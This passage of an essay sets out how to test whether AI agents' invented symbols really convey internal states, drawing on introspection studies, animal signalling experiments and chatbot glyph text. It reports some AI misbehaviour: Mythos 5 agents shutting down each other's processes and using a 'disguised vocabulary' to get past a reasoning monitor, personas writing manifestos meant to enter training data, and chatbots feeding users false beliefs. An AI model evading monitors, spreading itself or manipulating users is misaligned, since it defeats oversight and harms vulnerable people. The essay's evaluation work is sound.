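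The objection may be right for small models. In Llama-3.1-8B, *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) found that a general shift towards "yes" accounted for the whole effect, though it notes that larger models may differ. Lederman and Mahowald answer the objection well for their two large models by measuring the ratio of the probability of "yes" to that of "no", which reveals shifts even when "yes" is very unlikely. Injection in the middle layers often multiplied this ratio by 10 to 1,000 for the question about injected thoughts, but it lowered the ratio for questions whose answer was obviously "no".

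They also found that the wording of the prompt biased the models toward answering "yes". At many layers, the models said "yes" as often when asked whether another model had received an injection as when asked about themselves. Even at one of the better layers, Qwen claimed in 29% of trials to feel as though it had hands, and agreed in 16.3% that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. Both rates were below the detection rate at the same layer, so the bias doesn't explain the whole effect, but a raw count of "yes" answers would exaggerate it.

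Asking the model where the injection happened avoids the problem, because a bias towards "yes" can't help it choose the sixth position over the seventh. In *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) injected a concept at one of ten labelled tokens, or nowhere, and scored only the first token of the answer. Gemma-3-12B chose the right position in 66% of injected trials on average, compared with 10% for guessing, and correctly answered "none" in 88% of trials without an injection. The researchers had selected concepts that were easy to locate. They also found that one set of attention heads (the parts of a layer that bring in information from other tokens) influenced whether the model reported a change, and another set influenced which position it gave.

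Reporting the location of a large disturbance in the activations, though, is weak evidence that a model can report other things about itself, because the location is evidently easy to find. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) injected vectors into one of nine sentences and trained a linear probe to identify the sentence from the activation at the end of the prompt. In a version of OLMo 3 32B with random weights, the probe was right 37.2% of the time, compared with 11.1% for guessing. After the model had a little training on text, the probe reached 98.3%, while the model's own answers were still at chance. The fully trained base model answered correctly 89.6% of the time, but 37.7% when the vector was injected at a higher layer.

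Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) point out in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that "somebody altered my activations" and "my state is unusual" are true in exactly the same trials of Lindsey's experiment. So they added trials with no injection, in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with some concept. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B, which had both reproduced Lindsey's pattern, often reported an injection in these trials too. When the researchers offered "the text was manipulated" as a third answer, the models still couldn't reliably tell manipulated text from an injection.

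Singh and colleagues conclude that the models detect irregularity in general. They also argue that real introspection needs a representation about the model's own representations. A program that prints "my activations were altered" whenever some number exceeds a threshold would be right every time without monitoring itself in this sense. Zou and colleagues reply that detecting an anomaly counts as introspective access if the report depends on the internal change through an internal route. A developer doesn't need to settle this disagreement, because ZUV is correct if A's confidence is low, whether a researcher's vector or a confusing prompt lowered it. But the experiment does show that a report can depend on something broader than the state it names.

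No one has yet fully answered the objection that injected states are artificial. Rubin and colleagues used vectors four times as long as a typical activation. Sofroniew and colleagues drastically changed Claude's behaviour by steering it towards desperation with a vector only 5% as long as a typical activation. A model may be able to report a huge disturbance but miss a small one that affects its work. Strength settings also don't carry over between layers. *Did I See It or Think It?* reports that concept vectors in Gemma-3-27B grow about twentyfold between layers 21 and 41, so the same multiplier adds a much larger vector at layer 41.

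### Doing better than an observer

Another test is whether an outside observer could have made the report just as well. An agent has privileged access to a state if it can report that state better than an observer with the same visible evidence. Song and colleagues proposed a strict version in 2025. As Singh and colleagues describe it, the model's report has to be more reliable than any method available to a third party that uses the same amount of computation or less. If a small model that sees only the question and "1932" can guess A's confidence as well as B can from ZUV, B can run the small model and ignore A's symbol.

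*Looking Inward* (2024) tested whether a model can predict its own behaviour in imagined situations better than a second model with access to the first one's training data. If it can, it must be using something that isn't in the data. The paper reports that models did predict themselves better on simple tasks, but not on tasks with long outputs, such as writing a story. Singh and colleagues note that a model could gain this advantage by simulating its own answer, without inspecting its state.

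Singh and colleagues also describe a test that a model can pass without privileged access, although the test seems to require it. Earlier researchers had sorted sentences by a reading of Llama-3.1-8B's activations, shown the model some of the results, and asked it to sort new sentences the same way. The model did well, but the activations mostly reflected whether a sentence described something unethical, which anyone can tell from the sentence. Singh and colleagues repeated the test with a probe trained on shuffled labels, so that its readings no longer matched any obvious feature of the text. Accuracy fell almost to what the model would get by always giving the more common answer. A developer could make the same mistake with ZUV by testing it on obscure and famous bridges.

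The evidence on privileged access is mixed. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) tested 21 open models against the probabilities they assign to sentences, which directly measure what they have learned about grammar, and found that the models failed to introspect about that knowledge. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) reports that leading models have privileged access to how they will behave, but that success varies between models and tasks. Both findings can be right. A developer has to run the comparison for each agent and each symbol, because an agent's success at predicting its own choices wouldn't show that its use of ZUV depends on its confidence.

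### States that nobody injected

Concept injection uses foreign vectors so that researchers know what the state is. Training can provide similar knowledge about a state the model produces itself. In a 2025 study summarised by Singh and colleagues, Plunkett and colleagues trained models to make decisions using randomly generated weights, which set how much each feature of an option should count. A model might, for instance, learn to give an apartment's light twice as much weight as its rent. The models could then report their weights accurately. Because the weights were random, nobody could have guessed them from the question or from what people usually prefer. Plunkett and colleagues acknowledge that the models may have been reporting stored knowledge about themselves, not observing the decision as they made it.

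*Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) looked for a physical link between such a report and the behaviour. It trained models on decisions but not on reporting, and some could still report their preferences faithfully. Those models represented the preferences in the same place as the parts that seemed to produce the report. The result comes from one family of models with simple preferences, and the method can distinguish groups of faithful and unfaithful models but can't judge a single model, so it couldn't yet certify A.

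A trained-in preference is also a lasting disposition, whereas A's confidence changes from one answer to the next. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) is closer to A's case. It trained hundreds of versions of eight models to report simple internal signals, such as the activation of a single neuron. After ordinary training on correct reports, the models relied on things that accompanied the signal rather than on the signal itself, which the paper calls causal bypass. When the training included cases in which researchers had altered the signal, reports became more accurate for both natural and injected signals, especially on unfamiliar data. This is good support for including injected low confidence when teaching A to use ZUV.

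The developer can use four kinds of case to tell what ZUV depends on. Each column of the table shows what A would output if ZUV depended on one particular thing.

| Case | Low confidence | Any disturbance | The obscure question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Famous bridge, low confidence injected | ZUV | ZUV | Nothing |
| Famous bridge, "bread" injected | Nothing | ZUV | Nothing |
| Obscure bridge that A is unsure about, nothing injected | ZUV | Nothing | ZUV |
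| Obscure bridge that A is unsure about, high confidence injected | Nothing | ZUV | ZUV |

The vectors should all be the same length, and no longer than the differences in confidence that A shows in ordinary work. The developer should inject them below the layer that the dictionary's probe reads, to confirm that the measured confidence changed. Even then, the low-confidence vector might make ZUV more likely by a route that isn't involved when A's confidence is low without injection. The developer should therefore also compare answers with nothing injected, where the questions are equally obscure and the wording is equally firm but the probe gives different readings. If ZUV follows the probe there as well, a bypass becomes much less likely.

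## Running a full test with a sender and a receiver

The tests so far concern only A. A full test must also show that B reads the symbol and acts on it. Animal researchers must answer such questions by experiment because they can't ask animals what their signals mean, and two of their studies come close to the design needed to test a state language.

### Pigeons that reported drug states

Lubinski and Thompson (1987), in *An Animal Model of the Interpersonal Communication of Interoceptive (Private) States*, trained three pigeons as senders and two as receivers. Before each session they injected the sender with cocaine, the sedative pentobarbital or salt water. The sender then faced three keys, each lit with a letter that stood for "stimulant", "depressant" or "no drug". It earned food or water by pecking the letter that matched its injection. The senders needed about seven months of training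 to do this reliably. The receivers separately learned to match each letter to a second letter that stood for the particular drug.

The researchers then put a sender and a receiver in adjoining chambers separated by a clear plastic wall. The receiver pecked a key they called "How do you feel?", which lit up the sender's letters. After the sender pecked one, the receiver pecked a "Thank you" key, which showed it the sender's letter. The receiver earned grain by pecking the letter for the matching drug.

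Only the first exchange of each day counted, because a sender that had already earned food could repeat the letter that had worked. Over 40 days, every sender was right in at least 90% of these exchanges for each drug, compared with 33% for guessing. The sender and receiver were both right in 70% to 100% of these exchanges. The senders also classified two new drugs, pecking "stimulant" after amphetamine and "depressant" after the tranquilliser chlordiazepoxide in 23 of 24 first exchanges, so their learning was not limited to the two drugs used in training.

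The food rewards make it less certain what the letters meant. Pepperberg (2021), in *A Review of the Model/Rival (M/R) Technique for Training Interspecies Communication*, recalls that when earlier researchers used food to train birds to speak, every word became a request for food. Lubinski and Thompson let the senders eat and drink freely for a day, then switched off the food and water keys. The senders still chose the right letter 83% to 100% of the time, though the only reward was a flashing light. The light had always come before food in training, so the birds may still have been working for food. But all three letters earned the same reward, so a wish for food can't explain which one a bird pecked.

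A sceptic should accept the evidence about the senders because the researchers set the state, in an unpredictable order, and nothing else in the chamber showed which letter was correct.

The evidence about the receivers is weaker. In *Communication based on private states*, a comment on Lubinski and Thompson's (1993) later account of the experiment, Harrison (1995) pointed out that if the sender had pecked a random key, the receiver would have matched that letter just as well. In the experiment, the receivers saw only true reports, because the apparatus responded to a wrong peck by dimming the sender's lights and restarting the exchange. They also did about as well in daily warm-up trials, before the sender entered its chamber, as in the exchanges. They only had to translate one letter into another, and never had to do anything that depended on the sender's condition. A version of B that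 translated ZUV as "low confidence" and then copied the date anyway would pass the same test.

People also disagree about whether the experiment concerned feelings. *On the Origin of Interoception* (Ceunen, Vlaeyen and Van Diest, 2016) cites it among studies in which researchers changed an animal's subjective body state. In *Re: Communication based on private states*, Harnad (1995) replied to Harrison that, without the human labels, the birds had only performed a sequence of actions for food and water. He considered it an open question what, if anything, the birds thought they were doing.

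Mason and Lavery (2022), in *What Is It Like to Be a Bass?*, compare this kind of result with blindsight, in which people with brain damage respond correctly to things they say they can't see. Mason and Lavery suggest requiring more than 90% correct answers, penalizing errors, letting the animal decline to answer, and imposing a delay between the state and the report. The pigeons nearly met the accuracy standard, but they couldn't decline, and an error delayed them by only four seconds. A developer should let A decline, because that reduces guessing. This wouldn't show that A feels anything, since the 90% figure comes from what people and birds can do without awareness, and nobody knows the equivalent figure for a language model.

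### Horses that asked for blankets

In 2016, Mejdell, Buvik, Jørgensen and Bøe reported teaching 23 horses to use symbols on boards. A horizontal line meant "put a blanket on", a vertical line meant "take it off", and a blank board meant "no change". According to Horse Illustrated's *Horses Learn to Communicate Blanket Preferences with Symbols*, the horses first learned what happened when they touched each board, then practised when they were obviously cold or too hot. They all learned the system within 14 days.

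The researchers then tested 22 of the horses in different weather. On warm, sunny days, all 10 horses wearing blankets asked to have them removed, and all 12 without blankets touched "no change". MRCVSonline, a veterinary news site, reports that in cold rain the 10 with blankets touched "no change" and 10 of the other 12 asked for a blanket. So horses that wanted the same thing used different symbols, depending on whether they had a blanket on. A habit of touching one board in good weather and another in bad weather wouldn't produce this pattern.

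The handlers might have given the horses unconscious hints. To reduce this risk, they gave a piece of carrot for any board that made sense. One young horse, Blue, always asked for a change, apparently because he enjoyed making people work. An agent could develop a similar habit. If A's training rewards correct reports, and B always checks a date marked ZUV, A benefits from adding ZUV to any risky date, however confident A is.

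*The effect of weather conditions on the preference in horses* (Mejdell, Jørgensen and colleagues, 2019) reports 355 more tests of the same horses. Below −10°C, horses with blankets kept them in 80% of tests, and horses without them asked for one in 90%. Above 20°C, no horse wanted a blanket. In calm, cloudy, dry weather, the researchers' model estimated that horses were equally likely to choose either option at 6°C if they were wearing blankets and at −2°C if they weren't. The blanketed horses should have been warmer, yet they wanted blankets at higher temperatures, so some choices may have reflected reluctance to change. But the two groups were mostly different horses with different routines, which could also explain the gap.

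These experiments tested only the sender, because the receiver was a person who already knew the symbols. They also used the weather as a substitute for the horse's state. Nobody measured how cold each horse was, and the horses could have learned to ask for a blanket whenever they saw rain. On a cloudy day at −1°C, all four horses tested kept their blankets, while on a sunny day at −5°C, four of six asked to have them removed. This hints that warmth mattered, but the horses could also have been responding to the sight of sunshine. A better test would compare horses in the same weather after half of them had exercised.

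### Signalling without listening

Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019), in *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*, distinguish positive signalling from positive listening. An agent shows positive signalling if its messages are statistically related to what it observes or does. An agent shows positive listening if changing the messages it receives changes its behaviour.

Researchers found signalling without listening in small neural networks. Two agents played a game in which each one's reward depended on both agents' actions. The rewards changed every round, and both agents could see them and exchanged messages before acting. One agent's messages came to predict its next action, as if it were announcing its plans. In the smallest games, the researchers' measure of this relationship was 0.202. It was 0.198 when they trained agents whose messages were replaced with random ones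 before delivery. The original messages never reached the other agent and couldn't have helped it, so their relationship to the action wasn't evidence of communication.

It arose because the same layers produced the action and the message. When the researchers used separate networks, the measure fell to 0.028. A language model's layers likewise produce both its answer and any ZUV that follows, so ZUV could be related to A's state even if B had always ignored it.

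Lowe and colleagues therefore recommend changing the message and measuring the effect on the receiver. They warn against removing the message, because a network may fail on unfamiliar input even if the message contained nothing useful. *Learning Emergent Discrete Message Communication for Cooperative Reinforcement Learning* (2021) instead measures listening by training a classifier to predict an agent's actions from the messages it receives. This can mislead if both agents respond to the same visible facts, because the receiver's action will then match the sender's message even if the receiver never reads it.

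Listening can also be useless or harmful. *Biases for Emergent Communication in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2019) adds training rewards for both signalling and listening, but notes that most ways of reacting to a message make an agent worse at its task. The test therefore needs to measure B's score as well as whether its behaviour changes.

*Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?* (Zhang and Emu, 2026) applies these ideas to language models that send each other internal data instead of text. It compares the real message with no message, with a message the sender produced for a different problem, and with one the receiver produced for itself. On the MATH-500 benchmark, real messages raised the accuracy of one small model, Qwen3-4B, by 15 points. Messages for the wrong problem raised it by 8.33 points, so only 6.67 points came from the content. On school mathematics problems, real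 messages lowered accuracy by only 1 point, because receiving any message lowered it by 6.17 points and having the right one raised it by 5.17. A developer who compared B only with and without ZUV could therefore overestimate the benefit of the content or miss it.

### How much the symbol adds to the text

Mutual information, which Pearson-Vogel and colleagues used to compare a model's choices with the injected concepts, also measures signalling. If *S* is A's state, *M* is its message and H is uncertainty in bits, then

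*I*(*S*; *M*) = H(*S*) − H(*S* | *M*)

Suppose half of A's questions are about obscure bridges, and A's confidence is always low for these and high for the rest. A adds ZUV to every answer about an obscure bridge. There is 1 bit of uncertainty about A's state before we see the message and none afterwards, so *I*(*S*; *M*) is 1 bit, the highest possible score for two equally likely states. But A could get this score just by reading the question.

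To find out what the symbol adds, we have to hold the visible text *X* fixed:

*I*(*S*; *M* | *X*) = H(*S* | *X*) − H(*S* | *M*, *X*)

In this example, anyone who knows the pattern can tell A's state from the question, so both terms are zero and ZUV adds 0 bits. Lowe and colleagues found similar redundancy in their games, where a classifier could predict an agent's action from the visible rewards almost as well without that agent's message as with it.

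A result of 0 bits doesn't prove that ZUV is unrelated to A's confidence. A's confidence never varied within either group of questions, so these cases can't show whether ZUV would have changed with it. The developer needs the same text to appear with different states, which is what injection makes possible. If every prompt appears equally often with every injected state, the text contains no information about the state, and

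*I*(*S*; *M* | *X*) ≥ *I*(*S*; *M*)

The simpler measure then can't overstate what the symbol adds to the text. This holds only if A's answer is also fixed, because an injected state could make A's wording more hesitant. The developer should write the answers in advance, inject the state while A reads them, and let A choose only the symbol.

### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose a future dictionary has eight states, each with its own symbol and its own correct response from B. The developer injects each state into A 50 times, using the same 50 prompts and prewritten answers for every state. A would choose the right symbol in about 50 of the 400 trials by guessing, but it does so in 240, or 60%. Its errors are spread evenly over the other seven symbols.

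Before B sees a symbol, there are log₂ 8 = 3 bits of uncertainty. Afterwards, the indicated state has a probability of 0.6 and each of the others has 0.4/7, so the remaining uncertainty is

−0.6 log₂ 0.6 − 0.4 log₂(0.4/7) = 2.09 bits

and 3 − 2.09 = 0.91 bits get through.

Accuracy and bits measure different things, so a developer should report both. If A had confused the states only in fixed pairs, such as slight doubt with serious doubt, it would have conveyed 2.03 bits with the same 240 correct symbols. If it had consistently swapped the symbols so that each state got its own wrong symbol, its accuracy against the dictionary would have been zero, but it would have conveyed all 3 bits, like the codes described earlier that worked without being true. Small samples also inflate the number of bits. With 400 trials, a sender that chose symbols at random would appear to convey about 0.09 bits.

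B chooses the right response in 55% of trials with A's real messages. When the developer gives B symbols from other trials, its accuracy falls to 13%, about the same as guessing. So B is using the content of the symbols to choose its response.

These numbers also show that the developer should work on A, the sender. *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (2026) distinguishes between a format that can't hold the information, a sender that doesn't send it and a receiver that doesn't use it properly. The format isn't the problem, because eight states need only 3 bits and one token from a vocabulary of 150,000 can carry up to about 17. *StateBridge* (2026) gives the general limit as *K* log₂ *V* bits for *K* tokens from a vocabulary of *V*. B, the receiver, isn't the main problem either. If its errors are also spread evenly, it chooses the response that matches the symbol about 91% of the time,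 and its responses still carry 0.74 of the 0.91 bits it received.

### The controls

The developer should first run the prompts with nothing injected and allow A to send no symbol. The false alarm rate is how often A sends a symbol anyway. A text-only observer, as in the tests of privileged access, should then try to guess the state. In the injected trials, it should be right only 12.5% of the time. A higher score would mean that the text contained clues to the state.

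Three controls concern B:

- **Shuffled messages.** B receives a symbol from another trial. If it does just as well, it was relying on the text, or any symbol would have had the same effect.
- **A swapped lexicon.** The developer reassigns every symbol in B's dictionary to a different state but leaves A unchanged. In the example, B's score should fall to about 6%, below chance, because B would be following A's symbols to the wrong responses. If the score stays near 55%, B is responding to associations that the symbols already had, or to its earlier training, and not to the dictionary.
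- **Style-matched nonsense.** B receives "1932 VEK", where VEK looks like ZUV but has no definition. If B searches again as often as it does for ZUV, it is reacting to any strange word.

Other controls test how far the result extends. One uses combinations of symbols that the developer left out of training, to check that the agents haven't just memorised a list. Another uses a state left out of training. A has no symbol for that state, so it should give the nearest one or none, as the pigeons did with amphetamine.

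Testing the symbol on states that arise naturally shows whether it works outside the laboratory. Mason and Lavery describe rats that learned to press one lever after receiving a drug that causes anxiety, and later pressed the same lever when researchers exposed them to a cat. The equivalent test for A uses real doubts that the dictionary's probe identifies and that were held out from training. The text will no longer be the same for every state, so the observer becomes a serious competitor.

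The test should also compare B with a receiver from another model family that has only the published dictionary, because two copies of one model may understand each other through shared quirks. *Bayes-Sufficient Compression Is Not Enough* (2026) tests language model agents by replaying a fixed message and by swapping the sender. In this test, replaying A's recorded messages to both receivers would ensure that any difference in their results came from the receivers.

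The last control is plain English of equal length. If ZUV takes one token, the English word should too, so the developer could use "unsure" and train A to write it in the same cases. This comparison needs a larger sample than the others. With 400 trials for each version, the margin of error on the difference is about 7 percentage points, so a score of 52% for English and 55% for the new symbols wouldn't show that the symbols work better. Reducing the margin to 2 points would take nearly 5,000 trials of each. Zhang and Emu point out that failing to find a difference doesn't show that the difference is negligible.

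The table assumes enough trials to tell a real difference from noise.

| Result | Verdict |
|---|---|
| A's symbols match the injected states when the text is fixed, and B does much better with real messages than with shuffled ones | The symbols communicate these states, at least when researchers inject them |
| A's symbols match the states, but B does equally well with shuffled messages | A is signalling and B isn't using the content, so retrain B or give it a task where the state matters |
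| A's symbols match its states in ordinary work, but not when the text is fixed and the state is injected | ZUV may be a label for the topic, or A may not recognise the injected state, so compare natural cases with matching text |
| The symbols carry many bits, but A is usually wrong by the dictionary | A has a consistent code that differs from the published one, so nobody should rely on the log |
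| B responds to nonsense as it does to ZUV | ZUV works only as a general alert |
| Injected states pass, but natural ones fail | A has learned to report researchers' vectors, and ZUV isn't ready for use |
| B passes, but a receiver from another family fails with the same messages | The agents may share a quirk, or the other model may not follow the dictionary well, so test a third family |
| Everything passes, and English does equally well within a small margin | A can express its states, but it doesn't need a new language to do so |

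## Judging the symbolic writing that chatbots already produce

Most people who come across a claimed AI language will see it in a screenshot or a forum post, as strings of emoji, alchemical symbols or invented words, perhaps with a chatbot's claim that other AIs can read them. Unlike in an experiment, nobody set the sender's state, and often nobody outside the conversation knows what prompt produced the text. Such glyph text still has to meet the same standard of evidence as ZUV, which means checking whether anyone varied a state in the sender, whether a receiver acted on the symbols, and whether anyone tried the same thing with made-up symbols.

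### Spirals and alchemical signs

*The Rise of Parasitic AI* (Adele Lopez, 2025) describes a pattern found in hundreds, perhaps thousands, of Reddit accounts. Users reported that a chatbot, usually ChatGPT running GPT-4o, had "awakened" as a persona with its own name and interests. These personas wrote at length about spirals, recursion and their own awareness, so Lopez calls them spiral personas. The pattern was almost absent before January 2025, became common in April and began to fade in August.

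Users posted the personas' writing online. It included "seeds" (prompts meant to call up similar personas) and "spores" (files that define one persona so it can continue in a new chat or another company's model). Many messages included rows of emoji and alchemical signs, and some contained nothing else. The sign for fire, for example, stood for "The Flame", a common name for a persona's self-awareness. Lopez thinks some of these rows were meant as miniature spores or short statements of a persona's values.

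The seeds come closest to showing that another model can read this writing. Lopez tried a few on GPT-5, a later model, and about half produced a persona of the right kind. But most seeds describe the persona they are meant to produce, so they may work as ordinary instructions. Someone could test whether the glyphs have any effect by giving fresh models only the glyph strings from ten personas, then asking a judge to match the results to the original personas. A judge who guessed would get one match right on average.

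In one conversation, two personas switched to base64, a standard way of writing data as letters and digits. Lopez thinks their users probably no longer knew what the messages contained. The personas' spelling got much worse, but they answered each other, so messages did get through. The exchange was unreadable at a glance, but it didn't involve a new language. Base64 has public rules, and Lopez decoded the messages.

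### When different models translate the same glyphs alike

The best argument that glyph text means something is that different models translate it the same way. If fresh instances of models from several companies give the same translation, the user's earlier prompting can't be the reason. Lopez's post includes a small test of this.

Lopez gave one glyph message to five models and told them only that it was intended for an AI. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro responded with meditations on minds that nobody should chain, and Claude Haiku 3.5 gave a similar interpretation. Kimi K2 interpreted the message as advice on protecting human imagination while machines help us think. Claude Sonnet 4 denied on several attempts that the message meant anything, and Lopez considers one of these denials a lie. Lopez had to repeat some trials after leaving out characters, and asked some models for a more direct translation.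 Lopez concluded that the message conveyed something, but with "rather poor" fidelity.

One line of the message shows that the agreement comes from the ordinary meanings of the pictures. It has a compass, a rescue worker's helmet and a notepad, then an arrow, then a card index and a speech bubble. GPT-5 translated it as navigation, protection and recording leading to shared communication. Gemini wrote that dialogue needs principles that are guided, safe and recorded. Even Kimi, the outlier, advised knowing where you are going, shielding yourself and taking minutes before you publish anything. Most people could produce a similar reading by looking at the pictures. Lopez gives much the same explanation, that the emoji represent concepts and the mathematical signs serve as rough grammar.

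The agreement shows that models read the symbols in similar ways, as we would expect from models that learned from overlapping collections of text. Two strangers will agree on what a skull and crossbones on a bottle means, but neither learns from it how the person who printed the label was feeling. The instruction may also have contributed to the agreement, since the phrase "a message intended for an AI" encourages a reading about minds and freedom.

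The test had no made-up glyphs for comparison. A better version would use 20 real messages and 20 strings of emoji picked at random from those messages, with arrows and equals signs in the usual places. Two models would translate all 40, and a judge would try to match one model's translations to the other's. Suppose the judge matched 15 of the real messages and 14 of the random strings. The models would then be agreeing on what the individual emoji mean, which they can do even when nobody has written a message. If the judge instead matched only 5 of the random strings, the arrangement of the real messages would have conveyed something. The sender should also write down the intended meaning beforehand, because two models can agree on a wrong translation.

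Even a perfect score wouldn't show that the sender had expressed its own state. The translations are mostly maxims (for example, that emptiness is not an experiment), and none describes the sender's state when it wrote the message.

The test will also get harder to run. Lopez reports that many of the personas' manifestos are explicitly meant to get their ideas into later models' training data. A newer model may have been trained on the glyphs alongside someone's explanation of them, so researchers should use unpublished messages.

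### Two Claudes left to talk

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 (2025), the test report published with the model, describes 200 conversations between two instances of the model. Each ran for 30 turns, and the instances were told little more than that they could do as they liked. Nearly all the conversations soon turned to consciousness, then to gratitude and spiritual themes, and many ended in emoji or near-empty messages marked as silence. Anthropic calls this a "spiritual bliss" attractor, meaning a state that conversations drift into from many starting points. It also appeared within 50 turns in about 13% of automated tests in which the model had a specific task or role.

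The emoji counts are weak evidence of a shared vocabulary. The spiral emoji appeared an average of 15 times per conversation, or about 3,000 times across the 200 conversations, but 2,725 of those uses, roughly nine in ten, were in a single conversation. Only 33 conversations contained any spirals.

In *Claude Finds God*, an interview with two Anthropic researchers, Bowman and Fish, Jake Eaton describes the behaviour as a kind of feedback loop. Each reply depends on the text so far, so a warm message makes a slightly warmer reply more likely, and a row of spirals makes more spirals more likely, with no user to interrupt and ask for something else. When the researchers let the instances end the conversation, the instances usually did so after about seven turns, before they reached the emoji.

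The researchers also showed Claude the transcripts and asked what it made of them. Claude described the exchanges as positive, joyous states, if there was any experience at all. But an instance reading a transcript has the same evidence as any other reader. According to the card, small changes in prompting also dramatically shifted Claude's statements about its own consciousness.

A state inside the model could still help to sustain a feedback loop in the text. Researchers could steer the model with a "blissful" vector like the one Sofroniew and colleagues used, and count the emoji in its next message. If the count changed, the emoji would be at least a symptom of that state. Replacing them with random emoji would show whether the other instance used any information in them.

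### The language proposed on Moltbook

Moltbook is a Reddit-style forum for AI agents that opened on 28 January 2026. *The Devil Behind Moltbook* (2026) describes a post there in which an agent called SendItHighor complained that English was wordy and ambiguous. The agent proposed a language of 256 basic symbols, including Δ for transformation, ⊕ for creation and ⇒ for implication. At least two other agents replied with improvements and suggested using the language to control household and industrial devices. The paper concludes that the agents had formed a local standard that excluded human readers.

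That is a lot to conclude from a few replies. The agent defined the symbols, so the paper can explain what they mean, and the other agents needed no private understanding to comment on the proposal. The paper reports no test in which one agent sent a new message in the language and another acted on it. None of the three example symbols names a condition of the sender. Even if every agent on Moltbook had adopted the language, it might have been useful shorthand without being a language for expressing their own states.

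The claim also assumes that the agents were acting without people. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) likewise describes Moltbook as having no human users in the interaction loop. Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, questions this. The software behind the agents wakes them on a schedule, typically every four hours or more, so an agent left alone should post at fairly even intervals. Li measured this with the coefficient of variation:

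CoV = standard deviation of the gaps between posts / average gap

If an agent's gaps are 4, 4, 5 and 3 hours, the CoV is about 0.2. If someone also prompts it by hand and the gaps become 0.1, 0.2, 3.7 and 12 hours, the average is still 4 hours but the CoV rises above 1.

Of the 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 15.3% had a CoV below 0.5, which suggests that the agent ran by itself, and 54.8% had a CoV above 1, which suggests that a human prompted it. Li lists the private language among the stories that made Moltbook famous. None of the six viral phenomena that Li traced began with a clearly autonomous agent.

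The measure is indirect, since an unreliable server could also make an agent's posts irregular. A 44-hour shutdown of the site after a security breach provided a check, because owners then had to reconnect their agents by hand. Of the accounts that posted in the first six hours afterwards, 87.7% had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall, as we would expect if people were actively running those accounts. But regular timing doesn't show that an agent's ideas are its own, because a person may have written its personality file.

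Agents also need conversations to settle on a shared language, and Moltbook had few. Holtz (2026) found in *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* that 93.5% of comments in the first three and a half days received no reply, and that 34.1% of messages were exact copies of viral templates.

Li warns against dismissing it all as fabrication, because tens of thousands of agents really were reading and answering one another. In *Into the mist*, written four days after the site opened, Jack Clark expects more and more of the internet to fill with agents talking in languages that people don't understand, and proposes translation agents as the remedy. Lopez's experiment suggests that these translators would also need testing on meaningless messages, because a model may translate those fluently too.

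### Shorthand in a card puzzle

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes a different kind of symbolic writing in Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which are one model with two sets of safeguards. Researchers used automated tools to review several hundred thousand transcripts from the model's training. In a few kinds of tasks that involved very long reasoning, the model began to use invented jargon, odd punctuation and emoji. It usually returned to more normal language shortly before using a tool or answering a person.

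The most extreme case was a card puzzle. Near the end of training, most long attempts began in understandable language and gradually became incomprehensible. The card reporting this case includes an extract in which hyphens join card names, arrows, capital letters and skull symbols.

Readers can work out some of this writing. An arrow from the king of clubs to "t2" seems to mean moving that card to a particular column. The word "FULL" follows several groups of three cards, apparently ones that the model has set aside, and skulls tend to appear where a plan has run out of room. So the skull probably means something like "dead end", which would be a fact about the puzzle that anyone who knew the rules could check. This reading is a guess from one extract, but researchers could test it. They could stop the model partway, replace the skulls with another symbol or with "dead end", or delete them,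 and then let the model continue. If deleting the skulls led to more failures and replacing them did not, the model would be using the marks in its reasoning.

Belshaw, in *Can LLMs invent a "private language"?*, thinks this is closer to compression than to language, partly because the model returns to readable text when it reports its findings. Compression fits the abbreviations well, but it fits the rest of the extract less well, because that includes a German curse and a scream of more than a dozen letters, neither of which saves any tokens.

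Those outbursts might depend on an internal state of the model. Graders found that Mythos 5 was substantially more likely than an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.8, to produce bursts of frustration during training, though it expressed less frustration as training went on. But the graders judged only the text, and the model may just be copying how people write when they are stuck. Researchers could test this by comparing equally hopeless puzzle positions to see whether outbursts were more common when a probe for desperation gave a higher reading.

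If they did, a second agent could treat the outbursts as a warning to check the work for cheating, even though nobody designed them as a signal. But their absence wouldn't be reassuring, because Anthropic also found cases in which Mythos 5 stayed polite while its activations registered the user as abusive.

The same card describes an invented vocabulary with a more worrying purpose. Several Mythos 5 agents accidentally ended up in one workspace and began shutting down each other's processes. Some adopted what they called a "disguised vocabulary" because they wrongly believed that a filter was scanning their reasoning for certain keywords and stopping them when it found any. Anthropic observed this in only one incident, but a reviewer who dismissed all strange wording as noise would have missed an attempt to get past a monitor.

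### Why people take glyphs as testimony

A user can have understandable reasons for believing that glyph text comes from a mind trying to speak. The chatbot writes fluently in the first person. Since April 2025, ChatGPT has also been able to remember past chats, and some users attribute their persona's emergence to this memory. If the user shows the glyphs to another company's chatbot, that chatbot may well give a similar translation, which looks like independent confirmation.

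One commenter on Lopez's post objected to the comparison with parasites. They argued that if users believe they have met sentient beings in trouble, posting messages on their behalf is misguided altruism, and that we should study what these users believe instead of treating the text as an infection. Lopez replied that altruism and curiosity do play a part, but so does the inflated sense of importance that the chatbots encourage. The advice to study users' beliefs is useful to anyone trying to help them. Calling the text gibberish probably won't persuade someone who has seen two models translate it alike, but showing them a model's translation of random emoji might.

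The harm Lopez reports is mostly that chatbots reinforced false beliefs and that chatbot-written posts displaced users' earlier interests on their accounts. Some users had psychotic episodes, and the outcomes ranged from preventing a suicide to causing one. Lopez describes many cases as benign but, when pressed, couldn't honestly write that most were harmless. One person collected this evidence by hand from public posts, so we can't use it to estimate how common the harm is. The chatbot's effect is also hard to separate from other causes, since mental illness and heavy drug use were among the strongest predictors of who became involved.

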